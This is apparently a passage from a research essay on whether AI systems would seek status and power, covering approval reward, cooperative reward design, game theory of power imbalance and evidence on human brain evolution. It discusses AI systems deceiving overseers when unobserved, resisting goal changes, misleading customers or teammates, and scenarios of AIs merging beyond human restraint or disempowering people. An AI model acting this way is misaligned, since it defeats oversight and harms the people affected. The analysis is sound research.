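The step from Zoe's presence to her imagined opinion matters most for AI. If you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want you to notice it following rules, so it might still deceive you when you aren't looking. Approval reward responds to a person's thoughts and plans as well as their visible actions, so it can reward honesty that nobody else observes.

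Byrnes draws a much less comforting conclusion from this than Zador and LeCun do. He agrees that a machine needn't have human social drives, but he thinks those drives also restrain people. They make us care whether the person we are helping wants our help, and reluctant to carry out plans that our friends would find shocking. He expects a capable planner without them to be ruthless, treating people much as we treat a car engine or any other complicated mechanism. He also expects it to resist changes to its goals, whereas people are often happy for their values to change if their friends would admire the change.

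How far this applies depends on how developers build the AI. Byrnes says agents based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) will have no approval reward unless programmers deliberately include it, which nobody yet knows how to do. He doesn't think it can fit into idealised agents that simply maximise a fixed measure of value. Language models behave somewhat as if they had it, because they learn from human text. Byrnes takes no position on whether that behaviour will last, and doesn't expect language models to lead to fully general AI. The strongest current systems are language models that have also had a lot of training by reward, so they fall between his cases.

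If approval reward makes people both considerate and eager for admiration, developers who copy it into a machine to make it considerate might also make it eager for admiration.

### Status as an abstract aim

In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre challenges part of a common explanation for why people use condoms even though evolution favoured those who left descendants. According to that explanation, evolution couldn't make people want descendants as such, so it gave them desires for things they could sense directly, such as sweet food and sex, which used to go along with having descendants.

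Tyre argues that status is an abstract concept whose markers vary enormously. It may depend on money in one place and on military success or technical skill in another. Yet many people recognise it wherever they live, and spend decades pursuing it in careers that didn't exist when the human brain evolved. They seek reputation even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. Sexual attraction works differently. A man who learns that a woman is infertile doesn't usually find her less attractive, because his desire depends on visible features that once indicated fertility. The desire for status seems to respond to the concept itself.

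If evolution could make an abstract concept into a long-term aim, training might be able to do the same, and the aim might be status. Tyre concludes only that evolution's failure to make people want descendants needs some other explanation, and says the example doesn't show that alignment is easy. The example is little comfort to developers in any case, because evolution favoured status only as a means to reproduction, and many people now pursue it when it no longer serves that end.

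Tyre admits that the success may be partly an illusion, because "status" may just be our name for whatever people turned out to pursue. One commenter had learned that grooming is a mark of status among some primates, and said this hadn't made them want to be groomed. Another thought most people have several status-related motives, and said nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at exactly that.

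Byrnes replied to Tyre that approval reward can explain why people seek status on internet forums. In his account, it begins with the reactions of people we meet, and learning extends it to strangers online. It also relies on the overlap between the thoughts "I am happy" and "you are happy", so evolution couldn't have used the same mechanism to instil an arbitrary abstract goal. If he is right, the human drive for status is weaker evidence than it appears to be that training could instil any goal we choose.

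People may also learn to want status as a proxy for power, without having any basic drive for it. A child discovers that others listen to, help and make way for people they admire or fear, and so begins to value being admired or feared. This would explain why the markers of status differ between cultures, since children learn what brings influence where they live.

Byrnes regards the drives behind status as innate, and says that innate drives are much stronger in some people than in others. This suggests an objection to the view that people learn to want status. If status benefits nearly everyone, nearly everyone should learn to want it, but people in similar surroundings differ greatly in how much they care about it. The objection isn't decisive, because people also differ in how successfully they compete, and those who usually lose may learn to value other things.

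If the desire for status requires a special circuit, a machine will lack it unless developers build one or the machine picks up something similar from people. If the desire is a learned response to the benefits of rank, any capable agent that works among people or other agents could acquire it. Such an agent might keep seeking rank after it stopped bringing benefits, much as Langosco and colleagues' agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

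### What the view predicts

If Zador, LeCun and Pinker are right, an AI should not pursue rank when rank brings no other benefit. The hierarchies in Rachum and colleagues' study don't contradict this, because agents that dominated others earned higher payoffs. A fairer test would let agents give up some of their task reward for a higher place in a public ranking. The agents would have to believe, correctly, that the ranking didn't affect their resources, their supervision or which versions developers keep. An agent with no desire for status should then give up none of its reward.

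The view that power helps almost any goal leads to the same prediction, so this test can't distinguish the two views. Their predictions differ when rank is useful. On the first view, an agent that reasons well about how to reach its goals should then often seek rank, while LeCun would expect the motive to be weak and a simple safeguard to override it.

If an agent made sacrifices for rank that brought it no other benefit, that would refute the claim that AI systems won't want status. Pinker could still say that the desire came from the agent's training and not from its intelligence. He would find it much harder to explain why agents sacrificed more for such rank as they became more capable, even when their training included neither rivals nor human text.

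## The view that systems can be optimised to cooperate

If drives for dominance come from an animal's history, developers may be able to avoid them in AI systems by giving those systems a different history. They can train a system in settings where it succeeds by helping others. This approach, called cooperative optimisation, trains or selects systems for joint results.

People who are hopeful about cooperation make two claims. One is that designers can reward joint results, so that an agent gains nothing by beating its partners. The other is that competition itself produces cooperation, because groups whose members cooperate beat individuals who don't. If competition does this reliably, even systems that nobody trained to cooperate might do so.

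### Rewarding the team

The simplest method is to give every agent in a team the same reward, which turns the task into a common-payoff game. Obstructing a teammate then only hurts the agent that does it. Developers can also share just part of the reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI did this for the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. If ρᵢ is what player *i* earns by its own actions and ρ̄ is the team's average, player *i* receives

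*rᵢ* = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

OpenAI called τ "team spirit". At τ = 0 each player keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all players receive the team's average reward.

Partial reward sharing can leave a surprising amount of rivalry. Suppose a player on a team of five can gain 1 from an action that makes a teammate lose 2. The team loses 1 overall, so its average falls by 1/5. With a team spirit of τ, the player's own reward changes by (1 − τ) − τ/5, which is positive until τ reaches 5/6, so the player would still take the action at a team spirit of 0.8.

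OpenAI nevertheless started τ at 0.3 and raised it during training, to 0.8 in one run and 1 in another. Early on, a player that shares all rewards with its team has trouble learning which of its own moves were good, because its reward also depends on what its four teammates did. Working out whose actions earned a reward is called the credit assignment problem.

The problem gets worse as the team grows. If the contributions of *n* agents vary independently and by similar amounts, each agent accounts for only 1/*n* of the variation in the team's result, or a hundredth in a team of 100. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) likewise notes that a shared reward directly enforces cooperation but is hard to extend to many agents.

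One remedy is a difference reward, which *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes as paying each agent for its marginal contribution. If *G* is the team's result and *G*₋ᵢ is what the result would have been without agent *i*, the agent receives

*Dᵢ* = *G* − *G*₋ᵢ.

Suppose two robots carry a crate that takes two to lift, while a third watches. The crate would not move if either carrier were removed, so both carriers get full credit and the third robot gets none. The method is less helpful when efforts overlap. If all three robots carry the crate, removing any one of them changes nothing, so none gets credit.

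A difference reward evaluates agents individually without making them rivals. Agent *i* can't affect *G*₋ᵢ, so it can raise its own reward only by raising the team's result. If developers instead rewarded agents for contributing more than their teammates, an agent could gain by spoiling a teammate's work.

Shared rewards can also lead an agent to contribute little. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of language-model agents in which one planned and the other did the detailed reasoning. After training on a shared final reward, the reasoner often left its steps blank or copied the planner, and the pair's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4. This happened partly because the training formula divided each conversation's reward by its number of turns, which favoured short conversations, and conversations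 tend to be shorter when one agent contributes little. Removing the division helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

When a team of agents divides up research and shares a reward, a subagent can be rewarded for a misleading report because the main agent corrected it and the team got the right answer. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) avoided this problem by training only the agent that hands out the work. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained both, but had a judge label each report so that a subagent couldn't be penalised for a helpful report when the team failed, or rewarded for a harmful one when the team succeeded. On a test of difficult web searches, this raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points compared with sharing the reward equally.

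Judging contributions more finely is still rare. Only one of the 84 works that Zhang (2026) collected in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* explicitly estimated how the outcome would have differed without a particular message.

None of these failures involves agents trying to outrank their teammates, so they are mild evidence for team rewards. The agents fail because they learn too little about their own contribution to the team's result. But an agent that has learned to work well in a team may value the team's success, the reward itself or something else that was correlated with both in training.

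### Agents with different owners

Developers can share a reward only among agents they control. Cars from different manufacturers, or assistants that bargain for different people, have goals that partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposes a research programme to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and gives such cases a central place in it.

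Dafoe and colleagues thought that AI research had concentrated too much on pure conflict. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Yet 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

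The programme studies four things that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Suppose car A wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and car B would make room if it were sure that A wouldn't stay in B's lane. B has to understand what A is trying to do, and A has to signal its intention and commit to moving on. Institutions such as traffic laws can make that commitment believable.

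This research takes the agents' basic preferences as given. It could therefore succeed completely without showing that AI systems don't want power, since even agents that want power can often gain from a bargain.

Agents can learn to cooperate even when each is rewarded only for its own score. In the Google study *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, and had to work out from play which kind of opponent it faced. These agents learned to cooperate with one another. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that were told from the start which opponent they faced, ended up defecting.

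Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. Varied opponents teach an agent to work out whom it is playing and adapt during the game.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion, because an opponent can steer it into cooperating while giving less in return.
3. When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both become more cooperative.

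Facing diverse opponents led these agents to cooperate, which is encouraging because AI systems in use will meet many kinds of partner. But the agents learned to cooperate by trying to exploit each other, so we have no reason to think that either values the other's success.

### Why a team may still compete with outsiders

In the Dota 2 training, OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each player's reward. If one team earned an average of 6 and the other 4, their final averages were +2 and −2. Raising team spirit to 1 removed any reason to compete with a teammate but left the players with just as much reason to beat the other team. As Dafoe and colleagues point out, players in such games share interests only with their teammates.

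The same thing happens outside games. Firms can cooperate to keep prices high, and criminals use reputation systems to find reliable partners. The skills needed for cooperation can also be used against others. Understanding what someone needs helps an agent find a fair bargain or a weak point to exploit, and being able to commit itself makes its threats believable as well as its promises.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to do more good than harm. One reason they give is that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperative skill add up. But coercive gains cancel out only if both sides improve at a similar rate, which is plausible between similar AI systems but much less so between AI systems and people.

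They also describe competition between groups as one of the greatest drivers of the ability to cooperate. On this view, the remaining rivalry between teams helps make their members cooperate.

### How competition could produce cooperation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge developed this idea in a keynote talk in December 2025. He was responding to the fear, described in *Meditations on Moloch*, that competition among many AIs would strip away everything they value except success in competing.

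Millidge's first example is plankton. They compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced the others. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be good at everything, and when one species does very well, others gain by evolving to counter it. The example supports his claim that competition can preserve variety, but it doesn't show that competition preserves anything worth valuing, since all the kinds of plankton could do nothing but reproduce in different ways.

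Millidge's argument about people is more relevant. When individuals fight, those who form a group can overpower those who remain alone, so competition favours traits that hold groups together. Millidge thinks affection and friendship evolved in this way, and that anger evolved to punish cheats. He even defends envy, because it makes people resist anyone who becomes powerful enough to ignore the rest. He thinks AI societies might develop something similar, as many animal species did independently.

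He doesn't claim this will happen everywhere. It depends on several conditions, and AI systems may fail to meet some and far exceed others.

| Condition | Why it helps | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The others can restrain any one agent | Gaps in ability may become enormous |
| Positive-sum interactions | Both sides gain from a deal | Two AIs with single, opposed goals would have little to trade |
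| Memory and reputation | Cheating costs future partners | AIs may forget nothing and expect to deal with one another indefinitely |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate and plan together | AIs might pass their internal states to one another directly |
| Limited computing ability | Agents follow general rules such as "don't steal" | AIs might work out in every case whether cheating pays |

Millidge also says that many human values exist to prevent cheating and deception. If AIs could read one another's internal workings, deception might become almost impossible. They would then cooperate extremely well, but might have no use for values such as loyalty or trust.

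### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

We can calculate how much memory and equal power matter. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5.

Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both players follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then always defect". A player who keeps cooperating expects

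3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 5, followed by 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Defecting gains a player 2 now and loses them 2 in each later round. When δ is 0.5, there is one later round on average, so the gain and the loss are equal. When δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14.

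Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither can do better by changing alone. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. So it matters that AIs might deal with one another without a known end.

The calculation also assumes that a breakdown hurts both players equally. A much stronger agent may suffer little from retaliation, or may be able to take what it wants by force. Suppose it gets *p* in each round after cooperation breaks down, where an equal would get 1. It still gains 2 by defecting now, but loses only 3 − *p* in each later round, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 2 / (5 − *p*).

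| Stronger agent's payoff per round after a breakdown | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 or more | No chance is high enough |

Once the stronger agent does as well from conflict as from cooperation, the weaker agent has nothing left to threaten it with, even if the weaker agent is perfectly trustworthy.

Weaker agents can restore a balance of power by forming alliances. Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any other agent from being more powerful than all the others combined. An agent with 40% of all power can beat any one of six others with 10% each, but not all six together. So his condition of balanced power doesn't require every pair of agents to be equally powerful, provided the weaker ones can unite in time.

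However, very good cooperation might destroy the balance. Millidge argues that ancient Egypt didn't grow into a world empire because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Without these risks, cooperating AIs might merge into something so large that nobody outside could restrain it. Millidge accepts this possibility, though he thinks such a merged mind might have to offer values that its members could share.

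### Cooperation as a means

One commenter on Millidge's talk argued that he had blurred the difference between friendship and cooperation that lasts only while it is useful. People constantly form useful habits and drop them when circumstances change, as when a child who asks for lifts grows up and stops asking. An AI that had learned to cooperate because it was useful could drop the habit just as easily. Dropping it doesn't require enormous computing power, so the limits on an AI's ability to calculate would offer little protection. Only an agent that valued its partners for their own sake would remain loyal once betraying them became advantageous.

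Millidge replied that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always do so, and cited human evolution as a case where it did. People act on motives such as affection without calculating first, and these motives presumably spread because they made cooperation more reliable. It is still unknown whether training would give AIs motives of this kind or only make them good at bargaining.

Cooperation also doesn't remove the incentive to seek status. If agents choose partners by reputation, they will compete for prestige as a means of being chosen. Some may gain it by being reliable and others by making rivals look worse.

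### Whether powerful agents usually leave others alone

Another argument for optimism applies even if AI systems don't share our goals or like us. Brennan-Marquez draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents with conflicting goals seldom subjugate or destroy one another, and are much more likely to cooperate, avoid conflict or ignore each other.

Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young. The wolves may keep other predators away, and the monkeys' presence helps the wolves catch rodents, so the wolves have learned to leave the young monkeys alone. People could probably wipe out most jellyfish if they made it a priority, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. People ignore most of what lives in the sea.

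Brennan-Marquez doesn't think superior ability changes these odds. An AI that could destroy us more easily could also avoid us more easily or find more uses for us. We don't hire ants to inspect narrow pipes, largely because we can't explain the job to them, whereas an AI could talk to us. Brennan-Marquez therefore expects relations between humans and AI to follow the historical pattern.

The weakness in this argument is that the relative appeal of two options can change even if both come to require fewer resources. Suppose avoiding a nuisance takes 1 unit of resources a year and removing it permanently takes 1,000. Removal saves resources only after 1,000 years. If new technology cuts avoidance to half a unit a year and removal to 10 units, removal saves resources after 20 years. We don't know which requirement would fall faster for an advanced AI, but that is no reason to expect the old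 pattern to continue.

The historical pattern also offers limited reassurance. Most pairs of species barely compete, so counting them tells us little about cases where a powerful agent wants what a weaker one is using. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that people have destroyed rainforest species through indifference, and that an indifferent AI could do the same to us. In one of the optimistic outcomes, AI domesticates people as we have domesticated cats. Life might be comfortable, but on Carlsmith's account humanity's loss of all its power would still be a catastrophe.

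### Whether the cooperation would include people

Hendrycks warned that groups of AIs might do better without people, and Millidge accepted that "this cooperation doesn't have to involve humans". Commenters on his talk pointed out that people cooperate well with each other but have treated other animals badly. One compared AI societies to a world containing only corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but don't enjoy any of it.

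For now, people meet most of Millidge's conditions. We control the computers and the electricity, we can punish a system by retraining it or switching it off, and we and AI systems can do many things better together. A system with almost any goal therefore has a reason to cooperate with us. But this reason weakens as AI systems need us less, which raises *p* in the repeated game. We also communicate more slowly than they do, so including us in a joint decision might delay everyone else.

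Millidge tentatively suggests making as many AI systems as possible care about people, so that they can unite against any that don't. Their values needn't be identical if they overlap enough. He also hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let people take part more directly. The first suggestion is more practical, but it relies on developers shaping what AI systems value, because competition alone won't make the systems care about people.

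This makes it more important for designers to choose what to reward than to hope that competition will produce kindness. Designers can include people in the team by making a system's reward depend on how the people it affects fare, but this is hard to measure. El and Zou's seller was rewarded for pleasing customers and learned to mislead some of them.

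## Did rivalry between individuals enlarge the human brain?

Humans are the most intelligent animals, and many care a great deal about rank. If rivalry between individuals produced both traits, machines might also need rivals to become intelligent, and might come to want status and power. But if finding food or working together did more to enlarge our brains, the human case supports that argument much less.

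Most of the evidence concerns brain size, because skulls preserve it. Over about four million years, the brain tripled in size from the australopithecines, our small-brained early relatives, to modern humans. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy. It stops growing by the age of ten, long before the rest of the body matures. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) finds this pattern puzzling because it leaves people small, vulnerable and unproductive for years.

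### What comparisons between species show

Much of the support for the social explanation comes from the psychologist Robin Dunbar, who compared primate species in the 1990s. Dunbar divided the volume of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, by the volume of the rest of the brain. Species that lived in larger groups tended to have a higher ratio, but the ratio showed no relationship to the share of fruit in their diet. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien recalls being convinced by these results as a student.

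*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) challenged earlier studies, using many more species and a newer family tree. The family tree matters because related species often resemble each other through shared ancestry, so ten closely related monkey species don't count as ten independent cases. Diet predicted brain size, but several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, after allowing for body size. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought than eating leaves. In the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017), DeCasien says that foraging, social life and intelligence probably evolved together, and claims only that diet mattered more.

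Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared 83 primate species and 85 carnivores. They measured social life by group size and by a four-step scale from solitary to always living in groups. In primates, diet had the more consistent link with brain size, but social life also had some support. In carnivores, home range size predicted brain size best, and social life had no support. Bears, for example, evolved larger brains much as the dog family did, although most bears live alone.

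Evidence from other animals is also inconclusive. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the social explanation, while *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) favours an environmental one for octopuses, squid and their relatives.

### Why correlations cannot settle the cause

The link between brain size and group size could arise in several ways. Life in a large group may favour a larger brain. A brain that grew for some other reason may let an animal keep track of more companions, which makes larger groups possible. Or rich food may support both large brains and large groups.

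The link with diet is just as ambiguous. Karin Isler and her colleagues point out in a review that good food may matter either because finding it takes intelligence or because it provides the energy a brain needs. Dunbar and Shultz prefer the second explanation. Most primate species show no inventiveness in foraging and a few show a great deal, whereas brain size varies gradually across primates. They suspect that clever foraging mostly helped to feed brains that had grown for social reasons. But they acknowledge that nearly all the studies, including those that support their view, rest on correlations.

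González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, note that the human expansion happened in a single lineage, so whatever enlarged the brains of other primates need not have enlarged ours. Researchers can't rerun human evolution without rivals, but they can model it and change the conditions.

### An energy budget for a growing brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built such a model in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. It follows females from birth and divides each body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. A female's energy supply depends on her body mass and on how successfully she gets food. Her energy first maintains her existing tissue, and the rest goes into growth. Her genes determine how much of this remaining energy each tissue receives at each age, and this allocation evolves.

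Part of the energy that the brain uses pays for learning and remembering skills. Those skills bring in more energy, so a brain can pay for itself if it helps enough. In the simplest case, a female with competence *c* who faces a challenge of difficulty *d* succeeds a fraction

*c* / (*c* + *d*)

of the time. When she fails, she may still get some food with her mother's help, though less as she grows older. There are four kinds of challenge, which differ in whose skills count.

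| Challenge | Whose skill helps | What sets the difficulty | Share in the best fit for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological, such as foraging alone | Her own | The environment | 60% |
| Cooperative, such as foraging with a partner | Hers and her partner's | The environment | 30% |
| Competition between individuals | Her own | One rival's skill | 0% |
| Competition between groups | Hers and her partner's | Two rivals' skills | 10% |

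For each mixture of challenges, González-Forero and Gardner looked for a pattern of growth that no rare mutant could beat. They then searched all the mixtures for the closest match to a modern woman's brain and body. The best match had the shares in the last column and produced a brain of 1.28 kg, against a real average of about 1.31 kg. It also reproduced much of the timing of human childhood and adolescence.

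The percentages are shares of the challenges that a female faces. Discover's *Why Are Our Brains So Big, Anyway?* mistook them for shares of the brain's growth. In this model, only the ecological challenges enlarge the human brain, and the other 40% make it smaller.

### Why partners and rivals both shrink the brain

Cooperation shrinks the brain because a female can rely on her partner's skill. In the version that fits humans, partners with skills *x* and *y* have a combined skill of √(*xy*). If both have a skill of 100, so does the pair. If one of them raises her skill to 110, the pair's skill rises only to about 105. She bears the whole burden of the extra brain tissue but gets about half the benefit she would get alone, so selection favours a smaller brain. González-Forero and Gardner point to naked mole rats, which cooperate more in breeding than other mole rats do and have the smallest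 brains for their size.

The result for rivals is more surprising, because the model allows the kind of arms race that Humphrey described. But the race provides no extra food to support larger brains, since equally matched rivals still each succeed half the time. In some runs brain size rose and fell in cycles, and in others it collapsed because females did better by reproducing early than by growing.

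Rivalry between individuals did enlarge the brain in some runs, when learning kept bringing benefits as skills improved. Those runs produced larger brains and smaller bodies than ours, so González-Forero and Gardner rejected them. Their result is evidence against individual rivalry as the cause of the human combination of brain and body size, but it doesn't show that rivalry can never enlarge a brain.

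Human-sized brains also appeared only when learning continued to bring benefits in this way. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, because a young person who can draw on what others know doesn't soon run out of useful things to learn. Other people would then be essential as teachers. The model doesn't represent culture directly, however, so this part of the explanation is a conjecture.

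### What the critics said, and what came next

Dunbar dismissed the work as "garbage in, garbage out", according to Medical Xpress' *Can simulating evolution on a computer explain our enormous brains?* (2018). He objected that the social problem for primates is coordination, but the model represents it as cooperation. Shultz thought the results fitted a "socio-ecological" brain better than an ecological one. The anthropologist Robert Barton praised the attempt to weigh social and ecological factors together, but doubted that one general model could explain much, since different forces probably acted at different times. McElreath called the research incomplete, in part because it left out the idea that brains grew for cultural learning.

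Dunbar's complaint has some merit because of how González-Forero and Gardner set up their model. They had measurements for 13 of its settings, such as how much energy brain tissue uses. For nine others, they chose values within a reasonable range that best reproduced human growth when all the challenges were ecological. They added social challenges only afterward, which may have biased the model toward ecological explanations. But González-Forero had expected social challenges to enlarge the brain strongly, as Yeager reports in *What Made Human Brains So Big?*, so the researchers were not hoping to confirm this result.

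A more important limit for the question of status is that these females compete only for energy. Their chance of survival is fixed, there are no males to compete for, and nobody remembers who won the last contest. Rank can't bring allies or better mates, which are among the main benefits Humphrey's theory relies on. The 0% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of rivalry for rank.

González-Forero later changed the explanation considerably in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), which followed brains and bodies step by step through evolution instead of calculating only the end point. In this version, natural selection acts directly only on fertility, which depends on the number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries. Larger brains evolve as a by-product because, when ecological conditions are hard and learning continues to bring returns, mutations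 that enlarge the brain also tend to increase fertility later in life.

The brain is still useful in the model, because its skills bring in the energy that everything else depends on. The model assumes from the start that only follicles affect fertility, so the result doesn't show that selection ignored intelligence in our ancestors. González-Forero says the work illustrates why human brains could have evolved but doesn't establish why they did. The outcome also depends on the starting point, since ancestors with small bodies can lose their brains almost entirely under the conditions that otherwise produce a human brain.

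When González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model with fossils, it matched adult sizes well but growth towards those sizes less well. In the model, Neanderthal brains reached full size much too early, and those of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, fluctuated between 400 g and almost 1,000 g. The researchers call the answer relatively uncertain because it comes from a single model, and propose testing it against others. Such tests are now practical because a run that used to take about three days takes about four minutes.

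### When cooperation rewards a larger network

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, studied the decision whether to cooperate with someone who might cheat, which the energy model leaves out. They let small neural networks evolve in populations of 50. Each network played repeated games against every other, taking both players' payoffs from the previous round as input and producing a probability of cooperating. Some populations played the prisoner's dilemma and others the snowdrift game.

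| What the player and its opponent do | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| The player defects, the opponent cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| The player cooperates, the opponent defects | 1 | 2 |

A network's fitness was its average payoff minus a penalty for its number of neurons. Mutations could add or remove neurons, including some that carried memories from round to round. A network with no neurons always cooperated or always defected. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations and measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and network size, which appears in the Price equation.

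Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising from the level expected in a single round, which was zero in the prisoner's dilemma and about 23% in the snowdrift game. Networks that cooperated only with cooperators did well at such times, but they needed memory to tell cooperators from defectors. Once cooperation was common, simple networks that always cooperated could do just as well with fewer neurons. Defectors could then exploit these simple networks, and the cycle began again.

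An arms race could also start, because some networks cooperated at first and later defected, which favoured opponents that could recognise the trick. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence rose as conditional strategies became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, the friendlier conditional strategies increased this selection only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. At lower levels of cooperation, meaner strategies drove the selection for larger networks. Larger networks were associated with somewhat less cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and almost no change in average cooperation in the snowdrift game.

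This seems to contradict González-Forero and Gardner's finding that cooperation shrinks brains, but the brain has a different task in each model. In the energy model, partners pool their skills automatically and nobody has to choose whom to trust. In McNally and colleagues' games, choosing whom to trust is the entire task, and a partner's intelligence can't substitute for one's own. Our ancestors presumably had to choose partners and also pooled skills with them, so the net effect of cooperation depends on how hard it was to find reliable partners and how much less people had to learn when they had a good one.

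The games are also very narrow, since each population plays only one, with two possible moves. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty for extra neurons. The simulation shows that cooperation among potential cheats *can* favour intelligence, but it does not measure how much of the human brain's enlargement this explains.

### Rivalry between groups

Games between pairs leave out the sort of rivalry that Alexander thought had made humans exceptional, in which coalitions compete. Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, modelled groups whose members each decide how much effort to contribute. All members share the reward equally, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. Gavrilets asked when evolution would favour a better ability to work together, which he called α. If *n* members each make an effort *x*, the group's strength is

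*X* = *n*^α *x*.

Eight people who each contribute 1 have a combined strength of 8 when α is 1, and about 23 when α is 1.5.

In a game against nature, such as hunting, a group succeeds with probability *X* / (*X* + *X*₀), where *X*₀ is the strength needed for an even chance. If *b* is the benefit to each member and *c* is the loss per unit of effort, members contribute only when

(*b* / *cX*₀) × *n*^(α − 1) > 1.

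In a group of eight with *b* = *c* = 1 and *X*₀ = 2, the left side is 0.5 when α is 1, and nobody contributes. It rises to about 1.4 when α is 1.5, and people contribute. But the ability is unlikely to evolve from a low level, because being good at teamwork brings no benefit while nobody contributes.

Conflict between groups removes this obstacle. Each group's share of the resources depends on its strength relative to the others, so even a small effort wins something when the rivals are weak. Groups therefore always make some effort, and a better ability to collaborate evolves under a much wider range of conditions. By Gavrilets's approximation, this ability can still evolve if an extra unit of α reduces an individual's fitness by up to about 46% in a group of four, but only up to about 23% in a group of twelve. Gavrilets concludes that collaboration probably evolved first in fights between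 groups and later proved useful in hunting, the reverse of the order Alexander proposed.

Gavrilets's model is the strongest theoretical support here for a link between rivalry and intelligence, though it concerns rivalry between groups. González-Forero and Gardner found that conflict between groups usually makes brains smaller. The results differ partly because losing has worse consequences in Gavrilets's model, where the descendants of successful groups replace groups that fail. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a pair that loses a contest only gets less food. Gavrilets also tracks the ability to collaborate rather than brain size, and a species might become better at collaborating without much change in brain size. His result depends on winning groups replacing losing ones every generation, and he leaves open what happens if replacement is less frequent.

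### How much support is left for individual rivalry

The case for one-against-one rivalry as the main cause of the human brain's enlargement is weak. Comparisons between primates favour diet and allow some role for social life, but a group's size doesn't show whether its members are rivals or friends. The energy model gives individual rivalry no role, though it wasn't a fair test of competition for rank. The other two models give rivalry a role, but in both it depends on cooperation, since McNally's cheats need someone willing to cooperate and Gavrilets's groups win by working together.

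The human evidence undermines the claim that high intelligence has to come from rivalry between individuals, but it doesn't rule out rivalry as a way to build intelligence in machines. Arms races failed in the energy model because the contestants had to win the food for their own larger brains. An AI system in self-play doesn't face this constraint, because its developers supply the computing power whether it wins or loses.

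Brain size is a poor guide to what an animal wants. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) argues that it is a coarse measure even of ability, because the usual comparisons assume that whole-brain volume reflects one general ability. Looking at particular regions helps only partly. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) notes that the main changes in primate brains involved regions associated with understanding others. But an animal can use that understanding to outwit a rival, comfort a friend or learn from an expert, and the region would look much the same on a scan in each case.

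The models are no better at detecting a desire for rank. The females in González-Forero and Gardner's model have skills and a food supply but no preferences about other females. The number of neurons in McNally and colleagues' networks does not show whether their weights favour high payoffs or beating an opponent. Gavrilets comes closest to modelling a motive, because individuals in that model inherit a tendency to work for their group. Conflict with other groups strengthens this tendency, but every member gets an equal share, so individuals have no rank to fight for.

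## Do agents with unrelated goals become rivals for power?

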